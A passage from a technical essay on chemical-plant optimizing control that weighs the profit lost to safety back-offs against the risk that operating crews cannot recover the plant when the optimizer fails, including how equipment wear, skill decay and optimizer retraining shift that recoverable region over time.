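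In *Economic assessment of alternatives in optimizing control*, Figueroa, Bahri and colleagues (1994) measured how much back-off changes a plant's objective under different control schemes. A later study from the same group, *Economic impact of disturbances and uncertain parameters in chemical processes*, first calculated the loss without feedback control and then estimated how much of it each scheme could recover. In *Effect of disturbances in optimizing control*, Bahri, Bandoni and Romagnoli used the loss without control as an upper limit on the value of any control scheme. Their examples included an industrial distillation column.

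An evaporator modelled by Nabil and colleagues shows how large these amounts can be. It boils off solvent until the product is at least 35 percent concentrated. At exactly 35 percent, the plant would earn $693.41 an hour. With disturbances of about 10 percent, the concentration had to average 35.26 percent under a well-designed controller, and profit fell 8.5 percent to $634.76 an hour. Without a controller, the concentration had to average 39.75 percent, and the plant lost $414.92 an hour. By the measure that Figueroa's group used, the controller recovered 95 percent of the profit that the plant gave up without one.

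The shadow price in this example was $229.36 an hour per percentage point of concentration. Multiplying it by the back-off of 0.26 points gives about $60 an hour, close to the $58.65 that the researchers calculated. This is a weak test of the rule, because they built their loss estimate mainly from the same linear approximation. They also assumed that the controller knows the plant's complete state, so 8.5 percent is optimistic.

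A second example, a furnace that preheats the feed to a reactor, had three active constraints. The cheapest solution backed off from the limits on a temperature and on carbon monoxide, but kept the feed rate at its maximum because feed was worth the most. The lost profit was only $3.93 a day. A plant might also give its crew more time by backing off from a limit where doing so costs little. In the reactor, for example, slightly colder cooling water might cost less than a lower temperature.

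The Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated plant on which Alhazmi tested his controllers, has also been a standard test for economic studies. Ricker (1995) found its cheapest steady state, and Larsson, Hestetun and colleagues, in *Self-Optimizing Control of a Large-Scale Plant*, reproduced his result at a cost of $114.32 an hour. Running the plant near its published base case, as some early control designs did, costs more. The difference doesn't measure what it costs to keep the plant recoverable, because nobody chose the base case for how easily a crew could recover from it, and Ricker's optimum already includes safety margins.

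Five constraints are active at the optimum. Reactor pressure is at its maximum, reactor level is at its minimum, the agitator is at full speed, and a recycle valve and a steam valve are closed. Larsson and colleagues then asked what it would cost to keep three other quantities constant (the reactor temperature, the recycle flow and the concentration of one component in the purge gas) instead of recalculating their best values after each disturbance. The largest loss was $1.90 an hour, about 1 percent of the lowest possible cost under the same disturbance, $169.85 an hour. If operators also knew these constant values well, keeping the plant in familiar states would add very little to its operating cost.

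Holding the wrong quantity constant is much worse. The best purge flow is normally 211 cubic metres an hour. When the feed contained more inert gas, the plant needed at least 351, so with the purge fixed at 211 it had no workable steady state.

Some restrictions increase profit. In *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025), a plant produces antibodies continuously and has to discard any product in which a certain sugar structure falls below 35 percent. With an ordinary feedback controller, the average economic loss was 1.43 units. A filter that changed the controller's action whenever it predicted a violation reduced the loss by 26 percent, to 1.06, or by 10 percent with another setting. The filter saved money because it prevented violations that happen often and have an immediate cost. Failed takeovers are rare, so a restriction that protects against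 them could bring no return for years.

### When operators tighten the limits themselves

Operators also add their own back-off by tightening the limits in the controller. In *Switching off*, Boder describes a catalytic cracker whose operators gradually clamped nearly all the limits until the optimizer had no freedom left. Someone then switched it off, and it stayed off for quite a while. Boder calls clamped limits the most common problem he has seen with such controllers, but he directs a control consultancy and is mostly called to plants that have problems. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* reports that operators often narrow the limits and that plants then miss the expected benefits. Neither source gives a figure for the money lost.

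Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024), in *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, came closer to measuring the loss at a refinery. They studied 48 hours of data from a cracker's distillation column, where a predictive controller handled 47 variables. In one hour they examined in detail, the plant was at eight of its 58 limits. Operators had tightened three of these by between 0.28 and 1.83 percent, and kept one tightened for 12 hours before they restored it.

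The researchers' program ranks the limits by shadow price and recommends which ones to restore. It also checks each shadow price by solving the problem again with the original limit. The two methods agreed for all but one limit, where they differed by about 7 percent, so shadow prices work well for changes this small.

The chart of losses doesn't specify a currency, and the shadow prices are hard to convert into money. Two of the three tightened limits have the same shadow price, 9,999, which suggests the figure reflects a penalty built into the program.

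The program also cannot determine why an operator tightened a limit. Vargan and colleagues explain that operators usually do it to steady the plant during a disturbance and should restore the limit afterwards. But an operator might also tighten a limit to allow more time to respond if something fails. Before restoring a limit, the engineer should ask the operator who changed it, because the narrower limit may be the only record of where the crew thinks it can recover the plant.

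### A break-even calculation

Suppose managers are deciding whether to move the reactor from 9 K to 3.7 K. All of the following prices and probabilities are invented. At $50 per kelvin per hour, the move costs

5.3 K × $50 × 8,000 hours = $2.12 million a year

The crew has to take over twice a year. At 9 K it fails in 30 percent of takeovers, and at 3.7 K in 2 percent. The restriction therefore prevents 2 × 0.28 = 0.56 failed takeovers a year, and it breaks even if a failed takeover costs

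$2.12 million / 0.56 = about $3.8 million

Whether a failed takeover costs that much depends mainly on the shutdown system. If the system works, the failure ends in a trip, which might cost $500,000 in lost production. If it doesn't, the plant could have an accident like the one at Superior, which caused about $550 million in damage. If the shutdown system fails once in 100 demands, a failed takeover costs about $6 million on average, and the restriction is worth its price. If it fails once in 1,000, the average is about $1 million and the restriction costs more than it saves.

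The calculation so far compares only two temperatures. The response times from the earlier timing example, with a median of six minutes, show what happens at temperatures between them. Suppose that heating and cooling stop in 30 percent of takeovers and that crews always succeed in the other 70 percent.

| Move | Cost per year | Failed takeovers prevented per year | Cost of each one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
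| 9 to 7.7 K | $520,000 | 0.03 | $17 million |
| 7.7 to 5.5 K | $880,000 | 0.27 | $3.3 million |
| 5.5 to 3.2 K | $920,000 | 0.24 | $3.8 million |
| 3.2 to 2.6 K | $240,000 | 0.03 | $8 million |
| 2.6 to 1.5 K | $440,000 | 0.024 | $18 million |

The first step is almost as poor value as the last. At 7.7 K the plant gives up half a million dollars a year, but its crews fail about as often as before because nearly all of them are still too slow. A manager who agrees to a small restriction as a compromise may get very little for it.

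### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The table changes one input of the break-even calculation at a time.

| Input | Break-even cost of a failed takeover |
|---|---|
| As above | $3.8 million |
| $25 or $100 per kelvin per hour, instead of $50 | $1.9 million or $7.6 million |
| Five takeovers a year or one every two years, instead of two a year | $1.5 million or $15 million |
| 60 or 10 percent failures at 9 K, instead of 30 | $1.8 million or $13 million |
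| No failures or 5 percent at 3.7 K, instead of 2 | $3.5 million or $4.2 million |

If all four inputs change in the same direction, the result ranges from about $350,000 to $170 million. A single break-even figure is therefore not very useful unless the plant has measured some of the inputs.

The optimizer can calculate the shadow price, and the plant's logs record how often crews take over, but the failure rates have to come from simulator trials. The rate at 3.7 K is the hardest to establish, because showing that crews succeed 98 percent of the time takes 149 trials without a failure, but this rate has little effect on the result. The failure rate at 9 K matters much more and takes fewer trials to estimate. If crews fail in 15 of 50 trials, the true rate is probably between 17 and 43 percent. Assuming the other inputs are right, that narrows the break-even cost to between $2.6 million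 and $7.1 million.

The calculation also omits the back-off for disturbances at the lower temperature. Running at 2.7 K instead of 3.7 K, to keep fluctuations from pushing the reactor past the crew's boundary, would cost another $400,000 a year.

### Restrictions that change with the shift or the equipment

Suppose the two crews from the timing example, with boundaries of 7.4 and 3.0 K, each work half the hours. A fixed limit of 3.0 K, set for the slower crew, gives up 4.4 K during the faster crew's 4,000 hours, which costs $880,000 a year.

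With a separate limit for each shift, the reactor has to reach 3.0 K before the slower crew arrives, which takes about ten minutes under full cooling. In a distillation column that needs several hours to settle, the change could use up much of the gain. The limit would also be wrong whenever two operators swapped shifts and nobody updated the software. Managers would also be giving their fastest crew the least room for error.

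A limit based on the condition of the equipment avoids some of these problems. If fouling halves the available cooling, the boundary for a ten-minute crew drops from 3.7 to 1.8 K. If the cooler is fouled a tenth of the time, applying the stricter limit only then saves about $660,000 a year compared with applying it always. But this requires a reliable measurement of fouling, because if the measurement is wrong, the optimizer may run at 3.7 K with a cooler too fouled to support it.

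Limits can also follow a schedule. *Hybrid Gaussian Process Modeling Applied to Economic Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2021) calculates a separate back-off for each moment of a batch, then scales the back-offs until enough simulated batches stay within limits. A recipe could similarly use larger back-offs during the steps where crews need the most time.

Boder describes a simpler choice between letting operators change most limits, as most plants do, and locking some of them. Locking prevents operators from clamping the optimizer, but it also prevents an experienced crew from adding margin on a difficult night. For a limit that protects recovery, a plant could let operators tighten it at any time but require an engineer's approval to loosen it.

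### Paying for a wider region instead

Spending on the crew or equipment can move the boundary outward. In the reactor, each extra kelvin is worth $400,000 a year, so the value of an improvement is easy to calculate. The table starts from a crew that needs ten minutes.

| Improvement | New boundary | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| The crew starts cooling one minute sooner | 4.1 K | $155,000 |
| A better display cuts diagnosis from four minutes to one | 5.0 K | $515,000 |
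| The plant installs 20 percent more cooling | 4.4 K | $295,000 |

A display that cost $1 million would pay for itself in about two years. Training that saved a minute would be worth up to $155,000 a year, but the plant would have to repeat it as skills faded and people left. Extra cooling capacity lasts longer than training and also reduces the back-off for disturbances. Similarly, Nabil and colleagues found that in a simple model of a weight on a spring, raising the maximum force on the weight by a fifth cut the necessary back-off from 0.36 to 0.17 metres.

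The optimizer can also move more slowly, which gives operators time to follow what it is doing. Suppose it chooses a new temperature once a day, typically 2 K from the last, and takes two hours longer to get there. If every move is upward, the temperature is on average 1 K short during those hours, which costs $100 per move, or about $33,000 a year. Even a small benefit to the crew would justify that cost. In the reactor, though, slower moves do not change the boundary, because the time the crew has depends only on the temperature at the moment of failure.

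These values assume that the plant uses the whole improvement to run hotter, in which case crews will fail about as often as before. To reduce failures, managers have to leave some of the improvement unused, but the calculation gives them a reason to use all of it.

### Deaths and profit

One objection to these calculations is that a rare fatal accident should not be weighed against a steady profit. The operators and neighbours who bear the risk do not receive most of the money. The break-even figure can also range from $350,000 to $170 million, so a manager who wants a particular answer can probably find inputs that give it.

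Every running plant accepts some risk of death, and refusing to calculate that risk only hides the choice. But the calculation doesn't have to convert the risk into dollars. A plant can first set a maximum frequency for fatal accidents and then look for the cheapest way to stay below it.

The two approaches can lead to different decisions. Suppose the shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands, someone dies whenever it fails after a failed takeover, and the maximum acceptable frequency is one fatal accident in 10,000 years. The expected frequency is one in about 1,700 years at 9 K, which is too high, and one in 25,000 years at 3.7 K. The limit therefore rules out 9 K with the existing equipment, although the break-even calculation favoured staying there.

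Once the maximum is set, cost still matters in choosing how to meet it. The restriction costs about $3.3 billion for each fatal accident it prevents, after subtracting the savings from the trips it avoids. A second shutdown system that worked nine times out of ten when the first one failed would reduce the frequency at 9 K to once in about 17,000 years. If it cost $200,000 a year, it would meet the same maximum for about a tenth of what the restriction costs. But it would have to be independent of the first system, and the trip would have to lead to a state that was actually safe, unlike Safe Park at Torrance.

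## Long-term observation: how the recoverable region moves

A test or calculation of the crew-recoverable region applies to the equipment, the optimizer and the crew as they were on the date it was done. All three change over time, so an optimizer that stayed inside the region in its first year may be outside it in its third, even if nobody has altered a limit.

### Equipment that wears

In the one-variable reactor, the crew's boundary depends on their delay, the strongest available cooling U, and the rate a at which a deviation grows. Wear and maintenance change both U and a.

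Fouling reduces U, but the automatic controller compensates by cooling harder, so the loss shows only in the position of the cooling valve, not in the temperature trend. If the reactor loses 40 percent of its cooling capacity, holding it at 2 K takes 33 percent of what remains, compared with 20 percent when the equipment was clean.

Catalyst loses activity with age, and plants often compensate by running hotter, which brings them closer to their temperature limit. Maintenance can restore the recoverable region, but replacing the catalyst can also shrink it, sometimes more abruptly than aging does, because fresh catalyst speeds up the reaction. If it raises a from 0.1 to 0.12 per minute, the boundary for a ten-minute crew drops from 3.7 K to 2.5 K as soon as the plant restarts.

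Valves wear too. Some stop sealing, as the eroded slide valve at Torrance did. Others begin to stick. They don't move in response to small adjustments, then jump, which makes it harder for an operator to hold the plant steady by hand.

### An optimizer that changes its mind

Retraining can move the operating point a long way even when the new model differs little from the old one. Suppose the model estimates that a distillation column earns $1,000 an hour at high feed and normal pressure, and $990 at normal feed and low pressure. If new data or a new steam price raises the second estimate by slightly more than 1 percent relative to the first, the optimizer moves the column to the second point. The gain is a few dollars an hour, and the crew may have practised recoveries only from the first point.

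A new objective has a similar effect. If managers add a price on carbon emissions, the optimizer will shift toward states that save fuel, and some of these may leave less heat or flow in reserve. The software still satisfies every constraint, so its own checks would not prompt anyone to test the crew again.

### A crew that loses practice

If 15 percent of operators leave each year, 44 percent of those who ran the plant before the optimizer arrived are still there after five years, and 20 percent after ten. Retirement removes the most experienced people first. Those who stay have spent those years watching the optimizer run the plant, so they probably take longer to work out what has happened. If the reactor crew's delay grows from 10 to 13 minutes, its boundary falls from 3.7 to 2.7 K. With 20 percent less cooling as well, it falls to 2.2 K.

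No study of skill retention covered here followed control-room crews after an optimizer took over, so the best available evidence on how quickly delays grow comes from other skills and shorter periods.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies that trained people, left them without practice and then retested them. It measured the loss in standard deviations of performance. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) repeated the analysis on studies from the same era, but only for skills that involve physical movement. The table gives the average loss, with the number of results in brackets. The last column covers measures of accuracy.

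| Time without practice | 1998 analysis, all skills | 2023 repeat, motor skills |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| One to three months | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| Six months to a year | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

The first row of the 1998 column excludes gaps of less than a day. A loss of 1.27 standard deviations puts the average person at a level that about 90 percent of trainees exceeded right after training. But this figure is based on three results, and the abstract gives the loss as 1.4. Half of the 178 results came from gaps of one to seven days. The values in the 1998 column also fall before they rise, probably because the studies of different gaps used different tasks. A later analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear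 relationship with the length of the gap.

Tatel's main analysis used 457 sources from all years and treated time as a continuous variable. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations per month, and speed by 0.06. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a journal article with the same estimates, reports that people had lost half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months without use, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. US law requires refresher training for operators of hazardous processes only every three years.

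Recovering a plant is mostly diagnosis and decision, which Tatel excluded, so these rates should not be used to forecast performance in a control room. Arthur and colleagues found a larger loss for cognitive tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than for physical ones (0.75). The loss was also larger when test conditions differed from training conditions (2.07) than when they were the same (0.94). The 2.07 figure comes from only four results, but it is relevant to a crew that trained at one operating point and has to take over at another.

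Experience may slow the decline. *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills* compared groups of practising emergency physicians at different times after training in rare pediatric procedures. Performance was 15 percent lower after half a year, then stayed level for years. By four years it was no better than that of physicians without the training. If operators follow the same pattern, a plant that checks its crews in the second and third years could conclude that their skills have stabilized shortly before the benefit of training is lost.

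### Refreshers in a simulated plant

Annette Kluge's group at Ruhr University Bochum has studied a task much closer to plant operation. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018), 240 engineering students learned to start up a simulated plant that separates waste water into fresh water and gas. They had to set valves and heaters in the right order within three or four minutes while also checking a tank level.

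Each student trained for two hours in the first week and took a test in the third. In the second week, a quarter of them practised the start-up four times with the manual. Another quarter did one start-up as a test, without help. A third group rehearsed the steps in computer exercises without operating the plant, and the rest had no refresher. The researchers ran the experiment with three versions of the procedure, each with 80 students, and excluded 14 who had not learned it well enough. The table gives the average litres of purified gas in the final test.

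| Procedure | Practice | Single test | Rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 steps in a fixed order | 207 | 135 | 113 | 83 |
| Steps that depend on a temperature | 106 | 160 | 1 | 19 |
| Two sequences at once | 294 | 159 | 157 | 44 |

Students without a refresher had averaged between 337 and 490 litres after training, so they lost at least three-quarters of their output in two weeks. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best of four attempts in the first week with the first attempt in the third. This does not affect the comparison between groups. Across all three versions, students who had practised made the fewest mistakes. For the procedure that depended on a temperature, however, students who had a refresher did not, as a whole, produce significantly more gas than those who had none, and rehearsal did not help.

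Replacing hands-on practice with a quiz or a walk through the procedure might therefore help operators little when the right steps depend on the plant's condition, as they usually do in a recovery. The students were novices with two hours' training, so experienced operators would presumably forget less in two weeks.

The group tested the fixed procedure again, this time under stress, in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* (Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019). Before the final test, some of the 76 students had to give a mock job interview and do mental arithmetic in front of a cold, silent panel. Refresher training again improved performance. Stress did not reduce the amount of gas the students produced, but it made them worse at checking the tank level. A plant crew under stress may likewise carry out the recovery procedure correctly but miss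 a second problem elsewhere.

These experiments lasted weeks, whereas an optimizer may run for years. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), a review of 58 studies of complex tasks, found that participants in the experiments it covered went an average of 17 weeks without practice. It concluded that even minor refreshers help. Refreshers are mandatory in aviation, shipping and nuclear power, but not in every high-risk industry.

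### How the two regions part

An optimizer confined to states its data covers can widen that coverage by its own actions. Methods such as DeepThermal's deliberately allow some steps into sparsely recorded states. Each visit adds records, so the state counts as better known at the next retraining. Disturbances that push the plant outside the covered states have the same effect. The coverage grows this way while the crew gets no practice at recovering the plant from the added states.

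Suppose the reactor's records initially cover temperatures up to 2 K above normal, and the crew needs ten minutes to start full cooling. Engineers retrain the optimizer every six months. In each period, the optimizer takes the reactor 0.5 K above the recorded range, and the crew's delay grows by a minute. Both rates are invented.

| Retraining | Records extend to | Crew's delay | Crew can recover from |
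|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 K | 10 minutes | 3.7 K |
| First | 2.5 K | 11 minutes | 3.3 K |
| Second | 3.0 K | 12 minutes | 3.0 K |
| Third | 3.5 K | 13 minutes | 2.7 K |
| Fourth | 4.0 K | 14 minutes | 2.5 K |

The margin is gone after a year. After two years, the optimizer may run at 4 K, where the crew needs 14 minutes to start full cooling but has only about nine. By the measures engineers usually apply to a model's data, the optimizer has become steadily safer, because it now has thousands of records at 4 K, all uneventful.

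Stopping either process delays the crossing. If the crew still takes ten minutes, the optimizer crosses the boundary of the recoverable region at the fourth retraining. If the records never extend beyond 2 K, a crew that keeps getting slower can no longer recover the plant from 2 K after three and a half years.

Discarding old data makes the problem worse. Engineers have good reason to do it, since the equipment may have changed, but the oldest records come from manual operation. Without them, the states the crew knew best may fall outside the data support, and the optimizer would treat the route back to those states as unfamiliar.

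The simplest protection is to let the data-support boundary shrink automatically but expand only after someone has checked that the crew can recover from the states it would add. New records from beyond the boundary could still improve the model before the optimizer is allowed to use those states.

### Rasmussen's migration model

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described a similar drift in human organizations in 1997. In his model, people can vary how they work within boundaries set by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push away from economic failure, and workers look for ways to save effort. Together these pressures move everyday practice towards the safety boundary in steps that each make sense to the person taking them, and the boundary is hard to see until someone crosses it.

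A learned optimizer is an unusually pure source of economic pressure because it searches for cheaper states every hour of the day. It also relieves operators of work, which gives them less reason to resist it. Rasmussen mainly describes movement towards the boundary, but in the reactor example the boundary also moves towards the plant.

Researchers have used his model mostly to explain past accidents. The postponed repair and the reused variance at Torrance fit it well, but this is weak support, because an investigator who knows that an accident happened can describe almost any series of earlier decisions as a migration towards it. A real test would measure the distance to the boundary in advance at many plants, then check whether it shrinks faster where cost pressure is stronger. Plants with optimizers are good places to try this, because their data historians record every move and simulator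 trials can locate the boundary.

### Reviewing changes and dating approvals

The US process safety rule requires employers to review changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures before making them, except for "replacements in kind". A plant could classify a retrained model as a replacement in kind because the software and its limits are the same. The rule's list does not include personnel changes.

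Under a stricter procedure, engineers would run the old and new versions of the optimizer through the same simulated year of feeds, weather and prices. If the new version spent more than, say, 1 percent of its time outside the states from which crews had shown they could recover the plant, engineers would either restrict it or test the crews in those states before installing it. A new control-room operator, a cut in staffing or a change of catalyst would trigger a similar review.

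The plant could record each result in a dated certificate that names the region, the crew, the optimizer version, the condition of the equipment and an expiry date. The certificate has to allow for drift to remain true until it expires. If the reactor crew takes 10 minutes today but might take 12 before its next test, the certificate should permit only 3.0 K, even though the crew can now recover from 3.7 K.

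The skill-retention studies support giving certificates an expiry date but do not establish how long they should last. Engineers could start with three months, then test some crews at three months and others at six, and extend the period only if the six-month crews performed as well as the three-month crews. Certificates can also become a formality, as the yearly recertification of procedures at the Superior refinery did.

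### Manual running and its risks

Of these remedies, regular practice has the most direct evidence. The review *Surgery and technical skill decay* describes a trial in which 38 people without surgical experience learned two basic tasks. Those who kept practising maintained their skills, while those who stopped were worse after three months and worse still after six. In another study in the review, the skills of ten junior doctors deteriorated from the fourth month.

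Each operator has to practice often enough. If five crews share one manual shift a month, each crew gets a turn every five months. If two operators in each crew take turns at the controls, each runs the plant by hand every ten months. By then, at the rate for motor skills, more than half of the gain in accuracy would be gone.

A plant can track this with a simple indicator, the number of months since each operator last handled a given state manually. It should appear next to physical indicators such as how much further the cooling valve can open. But the time since practice is a rough guide at best. Tatel's analysis of accuracy accounted for the length of the gap, and results still varied far more between studies than chance would explain. The count should restart only after a session in which the operator moved the plant to a new state and back. Otherwise, a minute in manual would reset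 it.

A serious objection to manual running is that it may cause the upsets it is meant to prepare crews for. Suppose one manual shift in 200 causes an upset and a crew runs 12 such shifts a year, for an average of 0.06 upsets a year. Suppose also that this practice cuts the crew's failure rate when taking over from the optimizer from 30 to 10 percent. If the optimizer fails twice a year, practice prevents 0.4 failed takeovers a year and is clearly worth the risk. If the optimizer fails only once in ten years, practice prevents 0.02 failed takeovers a year and causes three times as many upsets.

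Upsets during practice should be milder, because practice can be scheduled for a quiet day, with extra staff present and the optimizer ready to resume. But the case for practising on the real plant weakens as the optimizer becomes more reliable, which is also when the crew has the least experience. A plant with a reliable optimizer could limit manual running to states well inside the region from which the crew can recover, where operators can relearn how the process responds, and use the simulator for failures, shutdowns and states near the region's edges.
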